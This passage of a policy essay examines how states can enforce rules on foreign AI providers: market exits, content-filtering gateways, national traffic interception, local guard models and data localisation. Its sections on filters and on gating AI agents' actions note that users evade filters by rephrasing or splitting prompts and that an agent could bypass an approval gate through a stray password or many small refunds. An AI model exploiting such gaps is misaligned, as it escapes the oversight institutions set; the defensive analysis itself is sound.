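OpenAI cannot have returned to Italy for the revenue it earned there. When the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, the company called the fine nearly twenty times its Italian revenue over the period concerned, which implies revenue below €1 million. But two weeks after the Garante's original order, Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, so leaving Italy could have led to leaving the EU, a much larger market.

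DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The Garante asked what personal data it collected and where the data went. The two companies behind DeepSeek answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores.

DeepSeek responded differently in South Korea two weeks later. It appointed a local representative, admitted that it had not given enough consideration to Korean privacy law, and on 15 February suspended new downloads while existing users kept their access. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent user data abroad without consent, including the text of prompts, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and stopped transferring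 prompts.

Italy has slightly more people than South Korea, so market size does not explain why DeepSeek responded differently in the two countries. The Korean regulator made complying easier by offering a defined way to return to the market and not cutting off existing users. DeepSeek had also had two more weeks to see how other governments reacted. These cases do not show how much each difference mattered.

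DeepSeek later made concessions in Italy too, in response to a less burdensome demand. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the competition authority had closed a separate inquiry after the company made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that the chatbot can invent facts.

Germany tried to enforce its data protection rules through the app stores. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to make its transfers of data to China lawful or to withdraw its app from the German stores. When it did neither, Kamp notified Apple and Google in June that the app was illegal content, using a procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act that requires platforms to examine a notice and decide on it, but not to remove anything. Google said it was reviewing the notice, and neither company announced a removal. The notice left the decision to companies within the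 EU's reach, but they had little reason to act without an order.

### Withheld features

A provider can withhold some products from a market without leaving it altogether. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple and Meta, both of which chose not to release their latest AI models in Europe. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple's complaint in 2024 concerned the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open up to competitors, so it illustrates the burden of European regulation in general rather than that of the AI Act.

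Meta and Apple both came back within about a year. Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025 with text chat only, and Apple's AI features arrived on European iPhones shortly afterwards. The EU got the products, but late and without some functions. Companies gain from making a law look burdensome, so their return is stronger evidence than their stated reasons for the delay.

A 2023 Canadian law required large platforms to pay for news. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada and kept everything else running. News mattered more to a search engine than to a social network. An AI provider could likewise drop image generation in a country that regulates images and keep its chatbot there, so the relevant V is often the value of one feature.

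### Can small states enforce their rules?

Hacker and colleagues think that small states can enforce their own safety rules on foreign AI as long as they target local deployers. They say that regulators of deployers would face less competition from high-paying employers for technical staff than regulators of the big developers do, and that competitors could sue firms that break the rules. They also want states to provide public testing tools, as Singapore has done with AI Verify, so that small firms can afford to comply.

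The argument depends on local regulators being ready to enforce the rules. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had given the Commission a contact point for their market regulators, though the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Enforcement also burdens local companies. A bank can filter its chatbot's answers or switch it off, but it cannot retrain the model, and fining the bank does not penalize the company that can.

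Lancieri and colleagues are more pessimistic. A digital service is cheap to supply from abroad, and a company can reward light regulation with jobs and tax revenue. They cite Ireland, which kept rules and taxes low to attract technology firms while other EU countries bore much of the cost. They still think outright evasion is fairly rare, because companies know that governments can extend their laws abroad. This deterrent is mainly available to large countries.

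The disagreement narrows once the rule is specific. Almost any country with a banking regulator can enforce a rule that banks must let customers appeal against a chatbot's decision. Fewer countries could enforce a limit on how well a model can hack, and Hacker and colleagues concede that deployers cannot deal with every risk from general-purpose models. They expect only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", to have the power to enforce their rules abroad.

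### When the home state cuts supply

A provider's home government can also overrule its wish to stay in a foreign market, as the American directive of June 2026 showed. China may be moving the same way. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The talks covered both closed and open-source models, including unreleased ones, according to PYMNTS's *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models* (2026). Officials also considered treating leaks or theft of the technology as a national security offence.

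Beijing has held meetings about limiting access to advanced models but has not yet made a rule. Trivium China, a consultancy, interprets this in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) as an attempt to gain the kind of control over releases that Washington already has. But Semafor pointed out that limits on open-source models could undermine Beijing's pitch to lower-income countries that Chinese AI is a development tool.

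Such limits would weaken a small regulating state's threat to switch providers. A country that can switch from an American to a Chinese model loses less when either provider leaves, so it can ask more of both. If Washington and Beijing ration access, the country has to bargain with them as well as with the companies. In August 2025 President Trump also threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory to American companies.

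### Acting together

Several small states can give a provider more reason to comply by adopting the same rule. If ten countries are each worth €8 million to the provider, together they are worth €80 million. The provider would build one filter for perhaps €6 million, allowing for extra languages, and bear the €20 million cost of setting a precedent only once. Complying would therefore cost it €26 million and preserve €80 million. The gain shrinks if each country adds its own definitions, because each variation needs its own settings and tests.

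Hacker and colleagues suggest that states should work through international standards bodies, where each country's body usually has one vote and the discussion is technical. The EU treats following recognised standards as evidence of compliance with its AI Act, so a small state that shapes a standard could gain influence over companies it cannot fine. But this route is slow, and late standards were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

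The bans on Grok in January 2026 are a partial test of what happens when several countries act at once. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot within days of one another, and all three had restored access by 1 February after X described new safeguards. Britain and the EU were pressing the company at the same time, so X's response can't be credited to the three bans alone. Still, the bans won more concessions from X than Malaysia's earlier notices had.

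A group of states can also split under pressure from a provider's home state. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed privileged access to the newest models for "trusted partners". CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned that allies would compete for places on the list. A government that hopes for a place has a reason to keep its demands on American providers modest, whatever it has agreed with its neighbours.

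## Can a state put its own filter between users and a foreign model?

A state that cannot persuade a provider to apply its rule can try to apply the rule itself by making requests pass through its own gateway server. The provider need not cooperate, because the gateway can connect to the model as an ordinary paying customer. Universities, companies and ministries already run gateways for their own people. Running one for a whole country is much harder, because the state has to gain access to encrypted text and then screen questions from millions of people without refusing too many harmless ones.

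### What a gateway does with a request

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi gives its doctors an American model through a gateway, and a doctor asks for a letter to Grace Wanjiru, born on 4 May 1981, about her test results. A gateway with every feature would work like this:

1. The gateway checks who is asking, usually with the login that the doctor already uses for email, and looks up what that person may do.
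2. It chooses a model and a region from the hospital's approved list. Letters to patients might go only to a data centre in Europe.
3. It strips out personal data. "Grace Wanjiru" becomes "Person 1", and the list that matches names to placeholders stays in the hospital.
4. A guard model checks the request against the hospital's rules, and the gateway refuses it, passes it on or asks the doctor to confirm.
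5. The gateway forwards the request under the hospital's account, so the provider learns that a hospital asked, but not which doctor.
6. The guard model checks the answer, and the gateway puts the real name back.
7. The gateway writes a log entry, which may hold the full text or only the time, the account, the model and the length.

Stripping personal data is not fully reliable. Software finds names, dates and phone numbers by their form, but "the only woman judge in Garissa" identifies someone without any of these. Stripping can also remove something the model needs, such as the patient's age in a question about a drug dose.

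None of this works unless the doctor's software connects to the gateway. The hospital can see to that because it owns the computers.

### Gateways inside institutions

Fontys ICT, the computing school of a Dutch university of applied sciences, ran a gateway for 300 users for six months. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) explains why the school wanted one. Students and staff were using ChatGPT, Claude and many smaller services through private accounts. Those who paid got better models, and students who built AI into their coursework often chose the provider with the largest free allowance. The school could not tell where their text went or how long companies kept it.

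Buying licences from one company for everyone would have cost more than the gateway. A bulk purchase through SURF, the Dutch education and research network, would have lowered the price but left the privacy questions unresolved. Running open-weight models on the school's own hardware would have taken money and staff from teaching and given students less exposure to the strongest models.

Fontys users saw a page much like ChatGPT's and logged in with their university accounts. The gateway sent requests to data centres in the EU by default. GPT-4o ran in Sweden, Mistral's models in Germany and several open-weight models in France. The school used models on its own machines for sensitive data. The Claude models ran only in the United States, so the school treated them as exceptions. To use Claude Sonnet 4, a user had to apply, explain the purpose and wait for approval, then tick separate boxes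 about where the data would go, the undisclosed training data, the risk of invented answers and the cost.

Huijts and Suilen report that their platform was reliable, with strong adoption and no privacy incidents. But they ran it themselves, and most users were computing students and staff, so a hospital or a tax office might fare worse. The lack of reported incidents is also weak evidence that none occurred, because the gateway logged usage but not content. If a student had pasted in a classmate's medical record, the log would have recorded only that a request was made and its length.

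The hardest part was deciding which models to allow. A few engineers decided informally, without written criteria, and added Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after its release. Huijts and Suilen conclude that this approach would not work at a larger scale and recommend a dedicated AI officer. A national gateway would need much more, including published rules and a way to appeal, because whoever edits the list decides which models a whole country can use.

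Sweden's Government Offices, which house the prime minister's staff and the ministries, used both a gateway and a block. The ban on using ChatGPT and Claude in a browser took effect on 26 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026). Staff who try to open either service on a work computer are redirected to Microsoft's Copilot. The office had approved Copilot after a risk assessment and extra safeguards, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

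The office's digitalisation director, Mikael Wettercrantz, was worried about staff using AI services with which the office had no contract. His concern had some basis. Dolejš's *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích* reports that an internal check at the Swedish Transport Administration had found staff entering sensitive information into ten different AI tools. The office did not object to the models themselves. Some of its staff can still use ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform, according to Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026).

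Public bodies can disagree about which tool is safe. SURF advised Dutch institutions against Copilot in December 2024 because its data collection was opaque, then lowered Copilot's risk rating to medium in September 2025. The Swedish office chose Copilot as its standard tool a year later.

A gateway also lets its operator drop a provider quickly. In early 2026 the US State Department removed Claude from StateChat, its internal chat platform, after President Trump ordered agencies to cancel Anthropic's contracts. Employees who had built custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them to another approved model, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). A state whose public services all used such a platform could credibly threaten to switch providers.

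These institutions control only their own computers, so a Swedish civil servant can still type the same question on a private phone.

### Reading a whole country's traffic

A government that wants to filter everyone's requests has to read traffic that phones and AI services encrypt. One way is to have equipment at the network operator impersonate the chatbot's server. The equipment decrypts each question, reads it, encrypts it again and passes it to the real server. Security engineers call this a man-in-the-middle attack.

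Certificates exist to prevent this kind of interception. A browser accepts a website's certificate only if an organisation on its list of trusted authorities has vouched for it. To run its filter, the state therefore has to get its own authority onto that list or get every user to add it by hand. Employers routinely add their own authority to work computers, which they set up themselves.

Kazakhstan has tried for about a decade to intercept encrypted web traffic nationwide. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, refused a request to trust a Kazakh certificate authority. A spokesperson told the Committee to Protect Journalists that the authority lacked the required audits and that there was evidence of its use to intercept traffic. In 2019 internet providers told customers to install a government certificate. That August the government halted the programme and called it a successful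 pilot that it might repeat, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. Later that month Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject the certificate.

In December 2020 the government tried again, requiring internet providers in the capital to block foreign sites, including Google and Twitter, for anyone who had not installed a new certificate. Within weeks Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla had banned this certificate too, according to MacRumors' *Apple and Other Browser Makers Ban Kazakhstan HTTPS Certificate* (2020). Firefox treats it as invalid even if a user has chosen to install it, according to Mozilla's *"Certificate cannot be trusted" warning in Kazakhstan*.

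Interception continued on a small scale. *Kazakhstan*, a study by the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) and two partner groups, draws on connection tests that volunteers run inside the country. Between 2021 and 2024 it found forged certificates for at least 14 web addresses, including Pinterest and several Russian and Kyrgyz news sites, on at least 19 networks. Each certificate was valid for only 75 days, and the authorities repeatedly let them lapse, once for almost two years. Then even people who had followed the government's instructions got a security warning, so the equipment could no longer read their traffic and served only as a crude block.

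A representative of Kazakhstan's State Technical Service gave the official reason in 2020, saying that about 70 percent of traffic was encrypted and that inspectors could not find prohibited content without this technology. He was right about the technical problem, which also applies to questions sent to a chatbot.

National interception may still be possible in some countries despite the browser makers' refusal. A state with a bigger market could press them harder, or require phones to come with its own browser. But AI services also have apps, and an app can reject every certificate except its provider's own. The state would have to defeat this check or block the app, and blocking is a different policy that requires no access to the text.

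Decryption would still miss many requests, because they start and end abroad. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools*, guidance for federal agencies, notes that people use these tools through browsers, apps and other services that embed them. Suppose a Kenyan student keeps lecture notes in an app with servers in Ireland and presses "summarise". The Irish server writes the actual request, attaches forty pages of notes it already holds, and sends everything to a model in Virginia. Kenya's networks carry only the click and the summary, so Kenya couldn't see the request even if it decrypted all of that traffic.

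AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, widen this gap. If a user in Nairobi asks an agent to find a flat, that one instruction might set off several hundred requests between servers abroad.

A state could instead ask the provider to run the state's filter on the provider's own servers, where the text is readable. That would deal with the encryption and most of the foreign traffic, as long as the app company told the provider which country its user was in. But the state would again have to bargain with the provider, which would have to build something for one country and defend it in others.

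### Guard models built for one country

Any filter has to work in the languages people use. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has built one of the better-documented local guard models. Singaporeans often write in Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil words, and general filters miss much of its slang. *LionGuard* (2024) describes tests of an earlier version of the model alongside three widely used filters. All three let through a comment that insulted people as "CECA", the name of a trade agreement with India that some Singaporeans use as a slur for Indian migrants. LionGuard caught that comment but missed an abusive remark about Malaysian residents that two of the general filters caught.

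*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, which government services use to check both questions and answers. A model from OpenAI first turns each text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A small classifier then uses those numbers to score the text for six kinds of harm and for being unsafe overall. The team trained the classifier on about 26,000 texts, most of them comments from Singaporean forums. Training takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor, so a ministry could update it the day a new slur appeared.

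The team compared it with commercial and open filters using the F1 score. This combines recall (the share of unsafe texts that a filter catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are right) into one figure of up to 100:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Filter | F1 on Singlish | F1 on Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | Not supported |
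| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 60.6 | 73.0 |

The scores come from RabakBench, a Singaporean test that the same group compiled, so they probably favor its classifier. Still, the classifier's lead on Singlish is large, and it comes almost entirely from local data. The same classifier averaged 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, and 81.5 when trained on both.

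LionGuard 2 did worse than filters from Google and Meta in Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages. The team tried machine-translating local comments to get more Tamil training data, but this lowered the scores. They suspect the translating model softened the insults or missed the context. A country with dozens of languages and few forums to collect comments from would face the same problem in many of those languages.

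LionGuard 2 is also better at recognising that a text is unsafe than at identifying the kind of harm. Every filter in the comparison scored between 30 and 70 on the separate harm categories. A government that refuses a citizen's request should be able to name the rule the request broke, and these filters would often identify the wrong one.

The Singaporean filter also relies on an American company. Every text goes to OpenAI's model before the local classifier scores it, and the team would have to retrain and retest if OpenAI changed that model. The Singlish score fell from 88.1 to 51.9 when BGE-M3, an openly available model, replaced OpenAI's. A state that builds its own filter because it doubts that foreign supply will last would have to accept a weaker filter or invest in the underlying language model too.

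### Ten million requests a day

Computing power would not be the main obstacle to a national filter. Tan and colleagues report that LionGuard 2 processes about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on a single processor. Ten million requests a day of 300 tokens each come to about 35,000 tokens a second, which would take roughly 116 processors if the load were even.

Errors are a much bigger problem, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that 0.1 percent of those ten million requests break the rule, and that the filter performs very well, detecting 95 percent of them and raising a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest.

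| | Breaks the rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 99,900 | 109,400 |
| Let through | 500 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 9 percent of the blocks are correct. For every forbidden request it stops, the filter refuses about ten harmless ones.

Good test scores can hide this. The same filter would have an F1 score of about 97 on a test where half the texts were unsafe, but its score is about 16 on the traffic in the table, because precision falls sharply when violations are rare. A developer's benchmark is therefore little help in judging a national filter unless it also includes the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

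The ratio of wrong to correct blocks is much worse for rarer offences. If only 100 requests a day were for help with a biological weapon, the filter would catch 95 and wrongly block about 100,000, more than a thousand for each correct block. For half of its blocks to be correct in the original example, the filter would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent, a tenth of the assumed rate.

The state could block far fewer harmless requests by sending the 109,400 flagged requests to a slower, more accurate model. If that model confirmed 95 percent of the real violations and 5 percent of the false alarms, the state would block 9,025 forbidden requests and 4,995 harmless ones. This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, but a history teacher's question about Nazi propaganda could easily confuse both. Human reviewers would do better on such cases. At a minute per request, though,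 checking all the flagged requests would take about 230 people a full working day, and most of what they read would be harmless questions from strangers.

The same filter is tolerable inside an institution. A bank whose staff send 20,000 requests a day would see about 200 wrong refusals, and an employee who gets one can call the help desk. The bank can also let its fraud team ask things that it forbids elsewhere. A state running a national filter can't tell who is asking and why as well as a bank can, unless it makes people identify themselves.

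These figures describe people who make no effort to get past the filter. People who do try can rephrase a question, ask it in another language or split it into harmless parts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also proves, under a common cryptographic assumption, that no filter much faster than the model it guards can catch every harmful prompt.

### Approving actions instead of text

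An agent can use software tools, for example to pay a refund or change a server's settings. These actions are easier to check locally than text, because they have a definite form. A filter can only estimate whether a paragraph is dangerous, but a payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, so a rule can limit the amount.

In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, He and Yu (2026) propose a design in which the agent can only submit proposals and never holds the passwords or keys that would let it act. Software controlled by the institution puts each proposal into a standard form that states what would change, under what conditions, and how to undo it. The software then scores the possible consequences as a weighted sum of five factors: how much the action would affect, what extra privileges it needs, how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how much is uncertain. A higher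 score can lead to stricter checks, including human approval.

If the proposal passes, the software issues a signed certificate for that one action, valid for a short time. A separate program, the broker, holds the keys. Just before acting, the broker checks that the signature is valid, that nobody has revoked the permission, and that the system has not changed since the approval.

In He and Yu's example, an agent tries to fix a service failure by changing a firewall. If it proposes opening a remote-login port to the whole internet, the software rejects the proposal. If it gets a certificate for a narrower change, but the institution withdraws its approvals before the change happens, the broker does not make the change. He and Yu tested a prototype on 2,500 proposals and describe their measurements as preliminary.

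The gate works the same way whether the model runs in Nairobi, Virginia or Hangzhou, since the systems the agent would change are local. It also avoids the encryption problem, because the institution receives the proposal directly. Regulators could require such gates in industries where they already license firms, such as banking, health care and electricity. Kenya's central bank could rule that no AI agent may move more than 50,000 shillings without a person's approval, and its inspectors could test compliance by having an agent attempt a larger transfer.

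This protection works only if the bank's systems accept changes from the broker alone. One forgotten administrator's password would let an agent bypass it. He and Yu note that a compromised source could send the gate false evidence with a valid signature. They also warn that steps which are each acceptable can do serious harm together. An agent allowed to refund 49,000 shillings at a time could do so a thousand times, so the gate has to check totals as well as single payments.

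This kind of gate also does not prevent harm done through words, such as a scam message that an agent drafts and a person sends. It does not cover agents that book, buy or publish on foreign services with the user's own accounts.

### The privacy cost

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, marriages and politics, often in more detail than they would give a search engine. A gateway collects all these questions in one place. Staff whose employer runs a gateway know about it and can keep private questions for their own devices. A compulsory national gateway would leave people no such alternative, and its records would attract foreign spies as well as the country's own police.

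Kazakhstan shows how broadly a state can use inspection powers. Officials justified the certificate as protection against cyberattacks and prohibited content. Yet OONI found that the country's networks blocked petition sites, the Russian-language edition of Amnesty International's website, and at least 73 sites offering VPNs and similar tools. Operators did most of this blocking without decrypting anything. The certificate would have let the same authorities see what people wrote as well as which sites they visited. It also weakened everyone's security, since whoever controlled the certificate authority's key could impersonate banks as easily as news sites. EFF judged that the programme had mainly compromised the security of Kazakhstan's own citizens.

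A state can reduce these drawbacks by leaving the checks to the bank, school or hospital that already handles the text, and forbidding it to pass the text on. It can also follow Fontys and log only who used which model and when. But without the text, a user who is wrongly refused cannot show an appeal body what they asked, and an auditor cannot work out the false-alarm rate. One compromise is to store the text of refused requests in encrypted form for a few weeks and open it only if the user complains. In the national example, that would still mean storing about 100,000 harmless questions a day.

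## Does bringing the model or its data inside the country give the state control?

A gateway can check questions leaving the country, but the model that answers them stays abroad. A government can instead require the provider to keep its users' data, or a copy of the model, in the country. Police can then seize the servers, and a court can give orders to whoever runs them.

How much control a state gains by bringing a model or its data inside the country depends on who holds the data, the decryption keys, the model's weights, the right to update the software, and the means to switch it off. If a hospital in Nairobi uses a foreign model, Kenya can directly command only the holders who are in Kenya.

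### Five ways to host a foreign service

The lightest arrangement is local data storage, where the provider keeps saved conversations in the country but may compute the answers elsewhere. OpenAI began offering this to business customers in India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea in May 2025. The saved files are encrypted, and the provider normally holds the keys, so police who seized the disks could not read them.

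Some cloud companies let the customer hold the encryption keys. The provider's servers must then request a key whenever they open a file, and the customer can refuse. This protects stored files, but the provider can normally still read questions sent to the model, because the model has to work on decrypted text.

Under the second arrangement, the provider also computes the answers inside the country, in its own cloud. In November 2025 Microsoft promised this for its Copilot assistant in 15 countries, starting with Australia, Britain, India and Japan. Users' questions then stay in the country in normal operation, but Microsoft still runs the servers and decides when to replace the model.

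A local company can also run the foreign company's cloud under licence. In China, 21Vianet does this for Microsoft. Customers sign contracts with 21Vianet, and the Chinese authorities give orders to a Chinese company.

The customer can also run the model on its own machines. Since 2025 Google has sold a version of its Gemini model that runs on a customer's premises with no connection to Google. Google encrypts the weights, so the customer can use the model but is not supposed to be able to copy it. With an open-weight model, the customer has the unencrypted weights. Kirill Dyakov, a Russian technology lawyer quoted by Osborn of Reuters in March 2026, said that Russian organisations could safely run China's Qwen or DeepSeek on their own machines because the data would never leave their systems.

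A foreign company can keep its product and replace the model inside it with a domestic one, as Apple is doing in China with Alibaba's Qwen.

| Arrangement | Data | Keys | Weights | Updates | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local storage (OpenAI in India) | Saved copy at home, live text may go abroad | Usually the provider | Provider, often abroad | Provider | Provider |
| Local processing (Microsoft's Copilot) | At home | Usually the provider | Provider, on local servers | Provider | Provider |
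| Local operator (21Vianet) | Operator | Operator | Operator, if its licence includes a model | Foreign company writes them, operator installs them | Operator at once; foreign company by ending the licence |
| Customer's machines, licensed model (Gemini) | Customer | Customer for its data, provider for the weights | Customer has an encrypted copy | Provider | Customer; provider by not renewing the licence |
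| Customer's machines, open-weight model (Qwen in a Russian firm) | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Domestic model in a foreign product (Qwen in Chinese iPhones) | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Domestic company | Domestic company for the model, foreign company for the product | Either company |

If a state only wants its police to be able to obtain records, the first row may be enough, provided the state can also compel someone to decrypt them. A state that wants to keep a service running after the provider leaves needs one of the last two rows.

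### What storage rules achieved in Russia and India

Since 1 September 2015, Russia has required companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases on its territory, though it does not forbid copies abroad. In August 2016 a Moscow court found LinkedIn, which had more than six million registered users in Russia, in breach of the rule. Network operators began blocking the site in November, after an appeal failed, and Apple and Google removed its app from their Russian stores in January 2017. LinkedIn still refused to move the data, and the block stayed.

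Russia treated larger services more leniently. Facebook and Twitter also kept their data abroad, and courts fined them 3,000 roubles each (about $50) in April 2019 and 4 million roubles each (about $63,000) in 2020. Russia blocked both networks in March 2022 over the war in Ukraine rather than data storage.

Many companies complied. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, said in 2021 that about 600 foreign companies' Russian offices had moved their data, and it named Apple and Microsoft among them. Microsoft had owned LinkedIn since December 2016, so the same corporate group had apparently complied for one service and accepted a block on another. Compliance put a copy of the data within reach of Russian courts, while blocking LinkedIn only made the site unavailable in Russia.

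India did better with payment companies. In April 2018 its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, gave them six months to start storing all data on Indian payments only in India. It wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to the records. Companies could still process a payment abroad if they brought the data back to India and deleted the foreign copy within a day.

Three American card networks were still out of compliance more than two years after the October 2018 deadline for storing payment data in India. The Reserve Bank barred American Express and Diners Club from taking new Indian customers from 1 May 2021, and Mastercard from 22 July. Existing cards kept working. The bank lifted the restriction on Diners Club in November 2021, on Mastercard in June 2022 and on American Express in August 2022, once it was satisfied that each company's data was in India. The restrictions therefore took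 six to sixteen months to work.

The Reserve Bank could bar card networks from taking new customers because they need its authorisation and reach their customers through Indian banks, which it also supervises. A foreign chatbot usually needs neither authorisation nor domestic banks to reach its users. But a ban on new customers is still a useful model for AI regulators, because its cost to the provider grows each month while people who already depend on the service keep their access. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek downloads worked similarly.

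Russia's card system shows that processing data locally can give a state control that storing it locally does not. After Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks in 2014 because of American sanctions, Russia required domestic card payments to go through a state-owned processing centre. When both companies left in March 2022, their Russian cards stopped working abroad but still worked inside Russia, because domestic payments no longer went through the companies' systems. A rule that only required payment data to be stored in Russia would not have kept the cards working there.

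### Local operators in China

Chinese law effectively requires foreign cloud companies to work through a licensed Chinese partner. Microsoft announced its arrangement with 21Vianet in November 2012 and opened the service commercially in March 2014. The Chinese cloud has separate accounts and data centres from Microsoft's worldwide one, and new features often reach it late. The arrangement gave China an operator that it can license, inspect and order to hand over data, but Microsoft still writes the software.

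On 28 February 2018, Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts, which hold photographs, messages and backups, to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. It had announced the change seven months earlier, soon after China's Cybersecurity Law came into force. Apple also moved the encryption keys to China. Until then it had kept them in the United States, and Chinese police who wanted an account had to go through the American legal process.

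The New York Times reported in 2021 that Chinese state employees managed the computers and that the Guizhou company legally owned the data. This ownership got around an American law that restricted what Apple could give the Chinese police. Apple said that it still controlled the keys and had never compromised its users' security. The documents that the newspaper saw showed that the government could now make its demands to a company it owned, but they did not show that it had read anyone's data.

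Both arrangements took less than two years, and both companies complied fully. China had a very large market and could credibly threaten to close it. Few countries that might copy the rule have the same leverage.

### China's register and the Chinese iPhone

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply the same approach to models. Companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Apps that use a model someone else has filed have a simpler registration process. In January and February 2026, 48 services and 46 apps or features completed these procedures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

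China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as content that undermines state power or discriminates. It draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95 percent, and at least 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 percent. This limit on wrong refusals is generous. The national filter in the previous section's example, which wrongly refused 1 percent of harmless questions, would have met it easily.

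The document also required companies that build on another firm's model to use one already filed with the authorities. This was a serious obstacle for Apple. Its set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, can pass questions to ChatGPT in other countries, but OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Apple talked to several Chinese companies and chose Alibaba, whose chairman confirmed the deal in February 2025. Baidu was expected at the time to play a smaller part, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026).

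The approval took much longer than the search. By June 2025 the applications had stalled amid the trade dispute between China and the United States, according to a Financial Times report summarised in iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025). The regulator published its approval on 15 July 2026. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that it cleared seven phone services at once, including those of Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi, its first approvals of AI made for smartphones. Apple applied through its Shanghai subsidiary. Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) reports that Alibaba's models received clearance in October for use in Apple's service.

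Apple gave developers a test version on 4 November, with Qwen built into its Siri assistant, writing tools and image search, and planned a public release in December. Levytam (2026) notes in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* that Chinese users would not get the new AI version of Siri. The process took about 22 months from the confirmed partnership to the planned launch.

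This arrangement gives China far more control than a storage rule would. The state chose which models Apple could use, tested them before release, and can give orders to Alibaba at any time. A February 2025 report cited in AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence is one step closer to launching in China* suggested that Alibaba could change the output to meet censorship rules. The requirement for a local model reportedly applied to devices bought in China, according to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, so a VPN may be little help in avoiding it. Someone who brings in an iPhone from abroad may fall outside it.

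A smaller country would struggle to do the same. It would need a domestic model good enough for Apple to put its name to, and a market large enough to justify two years of negotiation. Apple's sales in Greater China were about $64 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even in China, Apple controls the phone and its operating system, and decides which features use Qwen.

### Russia's sovereign and national models

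Russia also wanted domestic models, but most Russian models are built on foreign ones, so its 2026 AI law creates two categories. A "sovereign" model must be entirely Russian, while a "national" model may use foreign components if they carry an open licence.

The first proposal, published in March, was much harsher on foreign services. It would have let the government ban or restrict AI services, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that send Russians' questions to developers abroad. It would also have required services with more than 500,000 daily users to store Russian users' information in Russia for three years. Osborn noted that Western companies had refused demands of this kind before.

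The version that President Putin signed on 26 July 2026, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, covers only large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. It does not ban foreign models. The government can restrict them only indirectly, by listing cases in which organisations must use a sovereign or national model (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). The older rule on personal data still applies, so a Russian company may be breaking it if its staff type customers' details into a foreign chatbot.

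Both categories have to meet three conditions set out in Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary:

- The Russian state, or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship, controls more than half the votes in the company that develops the model.
- The company answers requests and stores data in data centres that are in Russia and belong to a Russian entity.
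- The model passes a check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

A model counts as national if a Russian company sets its essential characteristics and can change them. For a model to count as sovereign, its developer must also be able to reproduce the whole process of making it, including training.

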